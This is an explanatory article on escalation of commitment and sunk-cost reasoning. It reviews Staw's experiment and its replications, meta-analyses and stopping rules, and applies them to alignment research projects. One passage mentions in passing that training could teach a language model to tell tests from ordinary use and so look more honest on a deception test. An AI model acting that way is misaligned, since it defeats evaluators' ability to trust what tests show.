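# Escalation of commitment and sunk-cost reasoning in AI alignment research projects

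## What escalation of commitment is and how it is studied

Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a course of action after the evidence shows that stopping would be better. Individuals, teams, companies and governments can all do this, whether they are investing money, time, labour or emotional energy. Psychologists and management scholars have studied the tendency since the 1970s, often by giving students business scenarios, but also by studying banks, sports teams and public works. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, face the conditions for escalation whenever a project has taken months, the results are disappointing, and someone has to decide whether to continue.

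Kelly and Milkman's encyclopedia entry, *Escalation of Commitment*, reserves the term for cases where a person invests further despite objective evidence that continuing is unwise. Persistence alone does not qualify, since plenty of struggling projects deserve more money. The evidence must also be something the person could have had at the time. A team that continues at good odds and then fails has had bad luck, and an observer who starts from famous failures and works backwards will find escalation nearly everywhere.

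### Sunk costs, and escalation without them

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue more readily because more has already been spent. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, borrow an example from the economist Richard Thaler. A man wins a free ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy one for $12. When a blizzard starts, the winner decides to stay at home, but the friend wants to go because otherwise he will have wasted his $12. The friend has lost the $12 either way, so his choice should depend only on whether the game is worth three hours in the snow.

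The sunk-cost effect and escalation are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Someone can show the sunk-cost effect on a project that happens to be sound, in which case the bad reasoning does no harm. Escalation can also happen without the sunk-cost effect. Suppose a researcher inherits a project from a colleague who has left, so she has spent nothing on it herself. She carries on because she thinks it has a 40% chance of working, when the results so far support something closer to 10%. Her problem is overoptimism, and advice to ignore sunk costs wouldn't help her.

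That case is probably not unusual. Sleesman, who reviewed the escalation literature with three colleagues for the *Academy of Management Annals*, identifies excessive positivity as the factor that recurred across settings as different as failing start-ups, government programmes and climbs of Mount Everest in bad weather. Kelly and Milkman add selective attention to favourable evidence and the wish to look consistent to others. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) likewise treats the sunk-cost effect as one of several drivers of escalation.

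De-escalation means reducing or ending investment in a failing course of action. *Cutting Your Losses*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article on large computing projects, also counts a substantial change of direction as de-escalation, so the project need not be cancelled. For example, a research team could give up on a training method but keep the test set it built along the way.

The opposite error is premature abandonment, which means stopping a project that was worth continuing. Sunk costs can cause this error too. Heath (1995) argued that people sometimes stop investing because of what they have already spent, as if they had used up an allowance, even when further spending would pay for itself. A practice that simply makes people quit more often is therefore not obviously an improvement, since it might lead teams to abandon good projects as well as hopeless ones.

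### The forward-looking comparison

Whether stopping is a mistake depends on what else the person could do. The standard rule is to choose between continuing and the best alternative by comparing only their future costs and benefits. Heath describes this as one of the most basic principles of economics.

Take a researcher with three months to allocate. Three more months on her current project offer a 15% chance of a result worth 10 units (the units are arbitrary). Three months on a different project offer a 40% chance of a result worth 5. The expected values are

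0.15 × 10 = 1.5 for continuing, and 0.40 × 5 = 2.0 for switching,

so she should switch. The answer is the same whether she has spent two months on the current project or nine, because neither figure contains the months behind her.

The past still matters as evidence. Nine months of null results might be a reason to think the 15% is really 5%. Or the nine months may have left only a week of work, which frees the rest of the three months for something else. In either case the inputs should change, but the rule excludes giving any extra weight to the nine months themselves.

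Ignoring sunk costs can also favour expanding a project rather than stopping it. Arkes and Blumer retell a story about Thomas Edison, whose lamp factory was running below capacity in the 1880s. He proposed to run it at full capacity and sell the extra lamps for less than their total cost of production. His associates thought this was a terrible idea, but most of that total was sunk. Raising output by 25% added only 2% to the cost of production, and Edison sold the extra lamps in Europe for far more than they had added.

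### Measuring the sunk-cost effect

To show that past spending changes behaviour, an experimenter has to vary the spending while holding future prospects fixed. This is hard to do, and Arkes and Blumer's paper contains one attempt that does it well and another that does it less well.

Arkes and Blumer ran a clean test of sunk-cost reasoning at the box office of the Ohio University Theater. Their subjects were the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket for 1982–83. In an order randomised beforehand, the seller charged them either the normal $15 or $2 or $7 less, and told those who got a discount that it was a promotion. Arkes and Blumer dropped six people buying as couples, since partners would presumably decide together whether to go. That left 18 people at full price, 19 with the small discount and 17 with the large one. The tickets were colour-coded by price, so the experimenters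 could collect the stubs after each performance and count how many people from each group had come.

Everyone held the same booklet of tickets, but the price each person paid was random. If people had considered only future costs and benefits, the groups should have attended equally. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those given a $2 discount and 3.29 for those given a $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18 respectively, and the differences were no longer statistically significant.

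The design is elegant, but the data are rather thin. The groups were small, and the first-half differences were significant only on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. They would have missed the usual threshold on two-tailed tests. If the size of the sunk cost drives attendance, it is also a little odd that a $7 discount had no more effect than a $2 discount.

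The other study more closely resembles a research project. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine being president of an airline company that had put $10 million into building a plane invisible to conventional radar. With the project 90% complete, another firm begins selling a plane that radar cannot detect and that is much faster and far more economical. When asked whether the company should spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish its own plane, 41 of 48 students said yes. A second group read a version in which the company had spent nothing on the plane so far. In this version, an employee suggests using the last $1 million of research funds to build it, and the same superior rival is already on the market. Only 10 of 60 students said yes.

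Students in the second group might have refused because a $1 million plane sounded cheap and inferior. Arkes and Blumer therefore ran that version again with $10 million in place of $1 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. This makes that explanation less likely, but the groups' offers still differed. Only the first group could get a $10 million plane for one further million. A student who thought only about the future could reasonably find that offer more tempting, though not very tempting with a better plane already on sale. Roth and colleagues report that later researchers also criticized experiments of this kind for often confusing the sunk-cost effect with the completion effect, a greater willingness to continue when a project seems nearly finished. In the airline story, the project that money has already been spent on is also the one that is 90% complete.

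In one of two follow-ups that bear directly on research, Arkes and Blumer asked new groups how likely the finished plane was to succeed financially. The average estimate was 41% among those who read that the company had already invested and 34% among those who read that it had not, though the rival plane was equally good in both stories. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue, resulted from the decision to continue, or both. But if spending inflates the forecast, a researcher can apply the forward-looking comparison faithfully and still get the wrong answer, because the 15% she uses is too high.

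The other follow-up replaced "you" in the story with an "Acme Airline Company". In this version, 37 of 58 students (64%, down from 85%) would finish the plane, while only 2 of 37 would start it from nothing. So people recommended continuing even when judging someone else's project, though less often. Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion from that drop about the role of personal involvement. In a parallel pair of questions about two clashing ski trips, whether students had paid for the trips or won them made no detectable difference.

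Roth and colleagues call the choice in the theatre example a utilization decision, because the person has paid in full and only has to decide whether to use what they bought. Finishing the plane is a progress decision, which requires new money and pays off only if the project succeeds. Nearly all research projects involve progress decisions. Roth and colleagues pooled about 100 effect sizes and found an average of d = 0.58 for utilization decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Here d is the difference between two group means in standard deviations (0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium). They warn that these are net effects, and that the studies of progress decisions in particular may have picked up influences other than sunk cost.

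### Games, records and rational explanations

Other researchers have used games such as the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971. The highest bidder pays their bid and wins a dollar, while the second-highest bidder also pays their bid but gets nothing. Whoever is behind can always put off a certain loss by bidding a bit more. Wallis and Wallis, in *Descriptive Asymmetries In Evaluative vs Non-Evaluative Framing of The Dollar Auction*, note that the bids often rise long past the point where either player could gain from winning.

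Other researchers have used records from real organisations. Kelly and Milkman cite a study of professional basketball in which teams gave their top draft picks more playing time, and kept them longer, than performance alone justified. These records are realistic, but the sunk costs were not randomly assigned, and a team may know things about a player that the statistics leave out. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, reanalysed the basketball data, emphasising explanations compatible with rational behaviour.

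Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, simulated how managers recommit resources to a project. The simulation produced what looks like escalation even though the model contained no decision errors. An outsider who sees only that a team kept spending and then failed therefore cannot conclude that anyone reasoned badly.

### Four groups of causes

Barry Staw and Jerry Ross, two of the founders of this research, sorted the causes of escalation into four groups: project, psychological, social and organisational. (Staw's later version has five, according to PMI's *Project selection and termination*, but the four are still a convenient map.)

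Project causes are features of the project itself, such as its expected payoff, its remaining cost and how close it is to completion. In 1984 the psychologists Gregory Northcraft and Gerrit Wolf argued for taking these causes seriously, in an analysis that Arkes and Blumer discuss. They looked at experiments in which people wait for a reward while small losses pile up, and concluded that in many of them continuing was not necessarily irrational. It is like waiting for a bus, which is likely to come sooner the longer you have waited. Some projects are like that, but a project that will never pay off feels much the same to the people working on it.

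Arkes and Blumer proposed that one psychological cause of escalation is the decision-maker's wish not to appear wasteful. They tested this by asking students to imagine buying a television dinner on sale for $3 and later buying an identical one for a guest at $5. The guest cancels after both are cooked, and the student can eat only one. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner and 2 the $3 dinner. Since the dinners are identical, it is hard to see why anyone would prefer the $5 one except to avoid wasting more money. Another psychological cause is the need to justify one's own earlier choice, and the classic test of it is Staw's 1976 experiment with business students.

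Social causes of escalation include who is watching, what they will think, and how the group behaves. Giving the decision to a committee does not reliably prevent escalation. With more people, there is a better chance that somebody notices the project is failing, but there is also pressure to agree. Kelly and Milkman summarize the research as finding that groups escalate less often than individuals but go to a greater extreme when they do.

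Organisational causes include slow communication, internal politics and the difficulty of changing a large institution's plans. Ross and Staw's case study *Expo 86* (1986) traces British Columbia's decision to host a world's fair in Vancouver. The projected loss grew from $6 million in 1978 to over $300 million by 1985, and the provincial government held to its plans throughout. The case shows escalation on a scale that a questionnaire about television dinners can't, but a single case cannot separate institutional inertia from pride, optimism or electoral calculation, all of which may well have been at work.

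### Alignment projects

An alignment project is research meant to make AI systems behave as people intend, or to detect when they don't. One team might develop a training method that makes a language model less likely to deceive its users. Another might build a tool that searches a model's internal computations for signs of deception. Researchers typically compare the new method with a baseline, the simpler existing method that it has to beat.

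An alignment researcher's position is seldom as clear as that of the airline president, who knew that a better plane was on the market. Researchers disagree about what counts as success. A model may score better on a test for deception because training made it more honest, or because training taught it to tell tests from ordinary use. Much of the work also aims at systems more capable than any that exist yet, so a team can discount a poor result on today's models as premature, and a sceptic can discount a good one for the same reason. Negative results are often ambiguous too, since the idea may be wrong, the code may have a bug, the model may be too small, or the learning rate may be badly chosen.

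Those excuses are dangerous because any of them might be true. Kelly and Milkman report that escalation is more pronounced when people can blame a setback on unforeseeable outside events, because the original decision then still looks sound. A researcher could presumably blame a bug or an undersized model in the same way that the founder of a failing start-up blames a recession, but this is a guess by analogy. No published study appears to have measured escalation among alignment researchers, so nobody knows how common it is or whether they more often make the opposite error of abandoning projects too early.

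Large software projects may be the closest well-documented parallel to alignment research. *Cutting Your Losses* describes technically sophisticated projects as especially prone to escalation because of their complexity, risk and uncertainty. Its example is a child-support system that California commissioned in 1992, on a $75.5 million contract that was supposed to take three years. By 1995 the system was unfinished, and its estimated cost had reached $260 million. Alignment research is also complex and uncertain, but a research team has no fixed specification to deliver and can publish a failure as a finding, which might make stopping easier.

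Researchers also mostly invest months of their own time in a project, rather than money. Roth and colleagues excluded studies of invested time unless those studies put an hourly price on it, so their averages describe how people respond to money they have spent. Whether invested time affects decisions as strongly as invested money is a separate empirical question.

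## Which findings on escalation have held up

Much of the research on escalation goes back to one experiment by Barry Staw, whose most famous result has held up badly. Students in the experiment gave a project more money after bad news about it, but in two later and larger versions people gave less. The evidence is better for the responsibility effect, in which people invest more in a project they chose than in one they were assigned. It is stronger still for the sunk-cost effect, which seems to apply to time as well as money.

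### Staw's experiment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to act as the financial officer of a company in decline. The company had an extra $10 million for research and development, all of which had to go to either consumer products or industrial products. About half of the students chose the division themselves, and the others read that another financial officer had already chosen it.

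The story then moved forward five years. Some students read that the division with the extra money had returned to profit while the other's losses had grown, and the rest read the opposite. Every student could then divide $20 million between the divisions in any proportion. Staw measured commitment by how much they gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that, among students who had made the first choice, those who got bad news gave their original division 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million), while those who got good news gave it 46.0% (about $9.2 million). Staw also found that students who had made the first choice gave more overall than students who had inherited it, and that bad news raised allocations most among those who had made the choice themselves.

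Staw explained these results as self-justification. Cutting off the division would mean admitting that the first $10 million went to the wrong place, so the people who sent it there put in more, hoping to prove themselves right, while people who inherited the decision had no earlier choice of their own to defend.

It is hard to say whether any of these students made a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues reprint a version of the figures that students saw. Over the five years, the improving division goes from roughly breaking even to earning $1.28 million a year, while the declining division's annual loss grows from $1.12 million to $4.16 million. Students couldn't tell from the figures what another million dollars would earn in either division. A student might back the improving division because it is improving, or the declining one because it needs the help. The experiment can therefore show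 that responsibility and bad news change how people divide money, but not that people divide it badly.

### Attempts to repeat it

The first failures to replicate Staw's experiment came within ten years. Armstrong and colleagues describe a replication by Singer and Singer in which 96 people made the first funding choice and then got bad news about it. They put 46% of the new money back into the failing project, compared with 64.8% in Staw's experiment.

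Armstrong's team then adapted Staw's original materials to cover advertising and product design. All 365 of their students made the first choice themselves, so these experiments could test whether bad news makes people invest more, but not the responsibility effect. Averaged over seven comparisons, students gave their original division 54.1% of the money after bad news and 55.2% after good news. In the largest experiment, 61% said afterwards that they would have liked more information. They typically explained that they wanted to spread the money because they were uncertain, and to avoid abrupt changes until they knew more. Those are sensible reasons, with little connection to pride, for leaving some money with a struggling division.

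Two recent replications were larger than the original and stayed closer to it. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's materials into Polish and analysed answers from 365 people. Participants gave about the same amount whether they had made the first choice or inherited it (p = .828; values below .05 conventionally count as significant). They gave the original division more money when it was outperforming the other one. This is the reverse of Staw's result, in which students gave more after bad news, although Białek and colleagues call the two consistent.

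Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) publicly registered their plans, then ran the experiment online with 400 people (*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*). The table shows how much of the $20 million each group put, on average, into the division that had received the first investment.

| | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made the first choice |
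|---|---|---|
| Good news | $11.49 million (57%) | $9.02 million (45%) |
| Bad news | $8.41 million (42%) | $6.99 million (35%) |

The left-hand column is higher in both rows, so Dhanda and colleagues found the responsibility effect. The effect size was d = 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.60), close to the 0.49 they calculate for Staw's original. If you picked one person at random from each column, the person who made the first choice would have given more about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if responsibility made no difference.

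In Staw's experiment bad news raised allocations by about d = 0.55, but in the replication good news raised them by d = 0.53. Participants in the replication who had made the first choice and then got bad news gave the failing division 42% of the money on average, moving most of it to the other division. Individuals varied a lot (the standard deviation was about $5 million), so some people in this group must have given the failing division more than half.

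If self-justification drives escalation, responsibility should also matter most after bad news, when there is something to justify. Dhanda and colleagues found no sign of this. People who had made the first choice gave $2.47 million more than the others after good news and $1.42 million more after bad news. The difference between those two gaps was not significant, so it does not show that responsibility matters more after success. The gap after bad news is the one relevant to escalation. It is roughly d = 0.3 and is not among the four differences between individual groups that they report as significant.

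Chance is unlikely to explain why one team found a responsibility effect and the other didn't, because a sample as large as Białek's would very probably have revealed an effect of d = 0.41. The Polish participants were younger, and they read a translation. Białek and colleagues also left out a step in which Staw had asked students to justify their first choice briefly. They considered it a confound, since explaining a choice helps people remember the information behind it. But writing down reasons might also make people more attached to the choice, so leaving out the step could have weakened the effect. Nobody has tested whether it did.

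Results from other tests of responsibility are also mixed. Dhanda and colleagues also repeated a Hong Kong study about a $10 bet on whether a bus would arrive soon. Participants imagined either that they had made the bet themselves or that a friend had made it and passed it on to them. The effect of responsibility was large in the original study (d = 0.81), but it failed to replicate with 568 Americans.

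In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) recreated Staw's experiment using the standard methods of experimental economics, where participants usually play for real money. They found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the original investment and the news came with a financial loss. Perhaps responsibility matters mainly when people have something to lose, and Staw's participants did not, because the company was imaginary.

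FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a further replication attempt by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022, with a mixed outcome. They studied whether escalation falls when responsibility for the decision passes to someone else. They found no evidence of temporal stability in the first of their two experiments, so it is unclear whether any benefit from changing the decision-maker would last.

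### Self-justification or prior preference

Where the responsibility effect appears, it may come from people's preferences rather than from defending their egos. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2008), in *Preference-based escalation*, argue that people who choose a project usually do so because they like it. When an experimenter assigns the project, some of the people who receive it would have picked the alternative. The two groups therefore differ in their opinion of the project as well as in their responsibility for it.

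Simple numbers show how this could produce the whole effect. Suppose that people who prefer a division always give it $10 million of the $20 million, and people who prefer the other division give it $6 million. Everyone who chose the division prefers it, so they average $10 million. If half of those who inherited it prefer it, they average

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = $8 million.

The experimenter sees a gap of $2 million, although nobody in the example has justified anything.

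The two explanations lead to different predictions about people who inherit a project they like. If self-justification drives the effect, these people should abandon the project more easily than those who chose it, because they have no mistake to defend. If prior preference drives it, they should persist just as long. In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that both groups persisted for about the same time and reinvested similar amounts. Once the researchers accounted for preferences, responsibility made no further difference.

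Prior preference also fits the table above fairly well. Someone who liked a division from the start should give it more money whether the news is good or bad, which is what Dhanda and colleagues found. Self-justification explains less well why responsible participants gave so much money to a division that was already succeeding.

The choice between these explanations affects whether the extra investment is an error at all. Take two researchers who work on the same method for detecting deception in a language model. One chose the project because she thought it had a 40% chance of working. The other joined by assignment and would have said 20%. They then get a null result that is three times as likely if the method doesn't work as if it does. By Bayes' rule, each should divide the odds of success by three:

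- for the researcher who chose the project, the odds fall from 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 to 0.22, a probability of about 18%;
- for the researcher who was given it, the odds fall from 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 to 0.083, a probability of about 8%.

Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but the first has more reason to continue. Her original 40% may have been too optimistic. That is a different fault from refusing to admit a mistake, and protecting her pride would not fix it. Handing the project to someone new might not help either, if that person volunteered because they found the idea exciting.

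### Bets with real money

In most escalation experiments, participants don't gain or lose anything by their decisions. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, instead had people play a simplified form of poker for cash. A computer can calculate the odds for any set of cards, so the researchers could also tell which decisions were mistakes.

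In their second experiment, 49 people each played 150 rounds against a computer. In each round, the player started with 150 points and saw both players' cards and three of the five shared cards. Investing 50 points revealed the fourth shared card. The player could then quit and keep the remaining 100 points, or invest them to see the last card. A win earned 300 points and a loss earned nothing.

Let p be the probability of losing, and ignore ties, which were rare. Continuing is worth 300 × (1 − p) points on average, and quitting is worth 100. Continuing is therefore the better choice when

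300 × (1 − p) > 100, which means p < 2/3.

The first 50 points are sunk, so they play no part in the comparison.

Players continued too often when the probability of losing was above two-thirds (escalation) and quit too often when it was below two-thirds (premature abandonment). Anyone who judges odds imprecisely will make some errors of both kinds, but Doerflinger and colleagues also found that responsibility shifted the balance between the two.

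The player made the first investment in a third of the rounds. In another third, a computer adviser called "Random" invested or quit by chance, and in the rest, an adviser called "Maximize" invested only when the odds were favourable. Players were most likely to continue after making the first investment themselves, even compared with rounds in which they knew Maximize had made it. This led them to put too much money on bad cards, but it helped on good cards, because players were too quick to abandon rounds that an adviser had started.

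The researchers also tested the prior-preference explanation. Before the game, they showed players every opening set of cards and asked whether they would invest. Players who had said yes were more likely to continue later, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues would predict. Responsibility still had an effect after the researchers controlled for these answers, and did again in a third experiment with 80 people.

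This is evidence for something beyond preference, but the control may be incomplete. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much someone likes a set of cards, or whether they later change their mind. In their own rounds, players reached the second decision only if they had just chosen to invest, so they must have found those cards at least tolerable at that moment. In the advisers' rounds, they were sometimes stuck with cards they disliked. Two rounds with the same odds and recorded answer could therefore differ in how much the player wanted to play.

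In another experiment with real money, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) found no responsibility effect. They also found that larger past investments made people less likely to continue, though the same people showed the usual sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios. Doerflinger and colleagues suggest that those participants knew too little about costs and odds when they first invested to feel responsible for the result. That is plausible, but alignment researchers often know very little about costs and odds when they start a project too.

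An older experiment is a bit closer to research. As Doerflinger and colleagues describe it, Kirby and Davis had people solve anagrams with a particular strategy, told them it was failing, and let them pay to continue. People who had picked the strategy themselves invested more in continuing. However, the experimenters had made up the bad feedback, and they secretly gave everyone the same number of raffle tickets as a reward.

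### What the pooled studies add

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) averaged results across many studies to compare the many proposed causes of escalation. According to Doerflinger and colleagues, this meta-analysis found a small effect of prior preference and concluded that it was too weak to account for the whole responsibility effect.

Sleesman's team also compared studies in which participants made the first decision with studies that only told them they had made it, and found no difference in the effect. If preference mattered, the effect should have been larger when participants really chose, since people told they had chosen something might not like it. But Doerflinger and colleagues note that this result is also a problem for self-justification, because people should feel more need to defend a choice they actually made.

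Roth and colleagues calculated average sunk-cost effects that were roughly medium in size. Wang's *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments and reported a large effect, which was stronger when the imaginary project involved information technology. These results may not carry over to AI researchers, because many of the experiments in this literature are role-playing exercises in which participants, such as students, imagine running a project they have never worked on.

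Pooling studies gives a more precise average than any single small study and can show that an effect appears across many laboratories and scenarios. It can't correct a flaw that the studies share, such as scenarios with no right answer, and it can exaggerate an effect if journals prefer positive results. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.2, and many teams test it with 20 people in each of two groups. A result will usually be statistically significant only if the observed difference is at least d = 0.64. If journals published only significant results in the predicted direction, the published average would be more than three times the true effect, however many studies were pooled. With 200 people in each group, the threshold falls to about 0.2, so selective publication would exaggerate the effect much less.

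This is a good reason to give more weight to a large replication with a published plan than to an average of small older studies. The older averages aren't necessarily all badly wrong, though, and the ones for sunk costs can now be checked.

### Time as a sunk cost

In 2001, Dilip Soman argued that people are less prone to the sunk-cost effect with time than with money, because they rarely keep track of their hours as they do their money, and because time can't be stored or replaced. If he were right, this would be reassuring for researchers, who mostly invest time.

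Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated three of his studies with 821 Americans. Their paper was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before the team collected any data.

In one scenario, participants imagined having tickets to the theatre and a rock concert. They had spent more on the theatre ticket but preferred the concert. The theatre was chosen by 48.2% of participants when they had spent money, compared with 13.3% when they had spent time. This supports Soman's original finding, although his difference was larger (61.7% against 4.8%).

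Another scenario is closer to research. Participants imagined entering an engineering competition with either a rocket engine or a solar-powered pump. Both projects would take the same resources to finish, but last year's winner had also built a rocket engine, which made a second one less attractive. Some participants read that they had already put a lot of time or money into the engine, and others that they had put in none. The table gives the share who chose the engine.

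| | Already invested in the engine | Nothing invested yet |
|---|---|---|
| Time, original study | 20.4% | 19.0% |
| Time, replication | 34.5% | 7.1% |
| Money, original study | 55.1% | 24.0% |
| Money, replication | 31.0% | 10.9% |

In Soman's original data, past time had almost no effect. In the replication, it raised the share who chose the engine by 27 percentage points, compared with 20 points for money. Petrov and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, so the results don't show that time has a stronger effect than money. They also don't support the idea that researchers are less prone to sunk-cost reasoning because they invest months instead of dollars. Still, about two-thirds of the people who had imagined investing time in the engine gave it up.

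Converted to d, these effects are roughly 0.47 for money and 0.68 for time. The figure for money is very close to the average of 0.44 that Roth and colleagues found for project decisions, so that average probably wasn't just a product of selective publication. Petrov and colleagues cite several failed tests of the sunk-cost effect involving money, but the effect has held up in a large, careful replication, unlike the idea that bad news makes people invest more.

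The participants in these studies only imagined having spent their time. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. Still, 23% kept the ticket they had worked for. Ronayne and colleagues attribute about a third of this to the endowment effect, a tendency to value something more because one owns it. Researchers still disagree about whether mental effort alone can produce a sunk-cost effect, and one early demonstration failed in a series of direct replications.

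### Experts and repeated failure

The students in Staw's experiment got one report of failure and made one decision. People seem to behave differently when failures accumulate, and a researcher may get dozens of disappointing results during a project.

The most encouraging evidence comes from experiments with petroleum geologists, published in 1990. The geologists read about a drilling venture that had already produced several dry wells and decided whether to authorise money for another. The more dry wells there were, the less willing they were to continue, and the lower they put the chance that the next well would produce oil. The sunk-cost effect should have made them more willing to continue, because each dry well added to the sunk cost. University students given the same scenarios leaned in the same direction as the geologists, but the effect was much weaker and not statistically significant.

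A dry well costs money, but it also provides evidence. Geologists know how to interpret that evidence, and it apparently outweighed any urge to recover the money. Students with no knowledge of oil exploration presumably understood less about what a dry well meant. If that explains the difference between the two groups, expertise helps people avoid escalation because experts can tell what a failure means, and it will help less in fields where nobody can tell.

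Armstrong and colleagues cite earlier laboratory studies with similar results, in which people escalated at first but stopped as the negative feedback continued. In one experiment, 100 business students cut back after repeated losses, and they escalated less when they had another investment available. Early persistence could be reasonable, since a first failure may provide little information.

### What carries over to researchers

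The sunk-cost results probably carry over best, because the choice in the competition scenario is roughly the one a researcher faces when a rival method looks better than her own. Someone who has spent six months on a project will probably find it a bit harder to stop than someone who has put no work into a project at the same stage with the same prospects. But the size of the effect in a scenario that takes a few minutes to read is a poor guide to its size in a research group.

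There is much less reason to expect researchers to invest more because an experiment failed. In the large replications of Staw's study, people invested less after bad news. If researchers do escalate, they are more likely to pull back too little or too late. That would be harder to notice, because a team that drops two of its five experiments can truthfully say it responded to the evidence.

The finding about responsibility is harder to apply. Alignment researchers usually choose their own projects, often after writing a proposal that explains why the idea should work, so most of them resemble the students who made the first choice. They also tend to like what they chose, so an outside observer can't easily tell whether they are justifying their choice or honestly disagree. The practical risk is much the same in both cases, because the person who knows most about a project is also likely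 to think more highly of it than a typical colleague would.

Evidence is mixed on whether technical training protects researchers from escalation. Białek and colleagues found that neither numerical skill nor the tendency to reconsider intuitive answers predicted escalation, but they found no escalation overall, so there was little for either to prevent. In the poker experiments, people with better numerical skills made decisions with higher expected value. Ronayne and colleagues found that the tendency to reconsider intuitive answers did affect sunk-cost behaviour. A mathematically trained researcher may therefore have some advantage when she can calculate the odds of success, but she usually can't do that for a new alignment method.

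Geologists' good judgment may depend on clear feedback, such as a dry well. Alignment researchers rarely get feedback that clear, and a null result is harder to interpret than a dry well.

The case for persistence is also stronger in research than in poker, because a committed researcher may work harder, find the bug and rescue the project, while a player's belief in the next card can't improve it. Some commitment that looks excessive at the start may be useful later, and none of these experiments can measure that benefit.

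The poker results also suggest a risk for projects that change hands. Players gave up too readily on good cards when somebody else had made the first investment. If researchers behave similarly, someone who inherits a promising project from its founder could abandon it too soon.

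## Setting stopping conditions before the work starts

By the time a project is in trouble, the people running it have usually spent months on it, and they tend to think more highly of it than their colleagues do. A stopping condition lets them make part of the decision to stop or continue before then. It is a result, date or budget limit, written down in advance, at which a project ends or its team must justify it again. Experiments suggest that stopping conditions help, perhaps most when the project's owner doesn't choose them. But the evidence is thin and mostly decades old, and hardly anyone has tried to replicate it.

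### Writing the condition

Suppose a team is building a detector of deceptive model outputs, a program that flags text in which a language model is trying to mislead its user. The team tests the detector on outputs that people have already labelled as honest or deceptive, and the score is the fraction it classifies correctly. The best existing method scores 0.82. Before starting, the team could write down the following:

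- Result required: a score of 0.90 on a fixed set of 140 labelled outputs that nobody uses for training.
- Baseline: the existing method's score on the same 140 outputs, which is 0.82.
- Date: the last day of week eight.
- Who measures: a colleague from another project, who runs the test once.
- Pass (0.90 or above): the team tries the detector on a larger model.
- Fail (below 0.85): the team stops, writes up the result within a week and moves to a named alternative project.
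- Borderline (0.85 up to 0.90): the team gets two more weeks and one test on 600 new outputs, and stops if the score is below 0.86.

Each line settles an argument that would otherwise come up in week eight. Without a date, the team can treat any poor score as provisional. A score of 0.85 may also sound impressive if there is no baseline to show that an existing method nearly matches it. The comparison has to be fair too. If the team spends eight weeks tuning the detector and an afternoon tuning the existing method, some of the gap will come from the tuning.

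Naming the alternative project can help people decide whether to stop. Northcraft and Neale (1986), in *Opportunity Costs and the Framing of Resource Allocation Decisions*, argue that people often ignore what else they could do with the resources. After a setback, they see a choice between a certain loss and a gamble that might avoid it, which makes the gamble attractive. When Northcraft and Neale made the alternatives more explicit, people's decisions came closer to an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

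A borderline result can also lead to a smaller project, such as publishing the labelled outputs without the detector.

### Minimum targets and fixed rules

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence that a project is losing money. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* (Pala, Vriens and Vennix) lists six techniques from that experiment. In one, decision-makers wrote out minimum targets and agreed in advance to change policy if they missed them. This was among the three most effective techniques, along with making failure less threatening and judging people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. Another team later failed twice to reproduce the effect of judging people on how they made the decision.

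Simonson and Staw also asked some people to list the pros and cons of each option before deciding. Pala and colleagues interpret the results as showing that this did not reduce escalation. If so, a team that promises to think hard in week eight is less protected than one that sets a numerical stopping threshold before starting.

Simonson and Staw measured whether people put less money into a losing project, which doesn't establish whether they made better decisions. In the large replications of Staw's earlier experiment, people already gave less after bad news, without any technique to discourage them. A technique that lowers the amount further could correct an error or make people abandon projects too readily.

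The most relevant experiments used senior executives. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, found that executives tended to stay committed to new products that were failing, and tested five aids meant to reduce this tendency:

- drawing attention to uncertainty and possible bad outcomes
- drawing attention to what else the money could do
- having executives commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own
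- having them commit to a predetermined rule
- giving the decision to someone new

Better information and rules that executives wrote for themselves did little to reduce the bias. Bringing in a new decision-maker worked best, followed closely by a predetermined rule. None of the five methods eliminated the bias.

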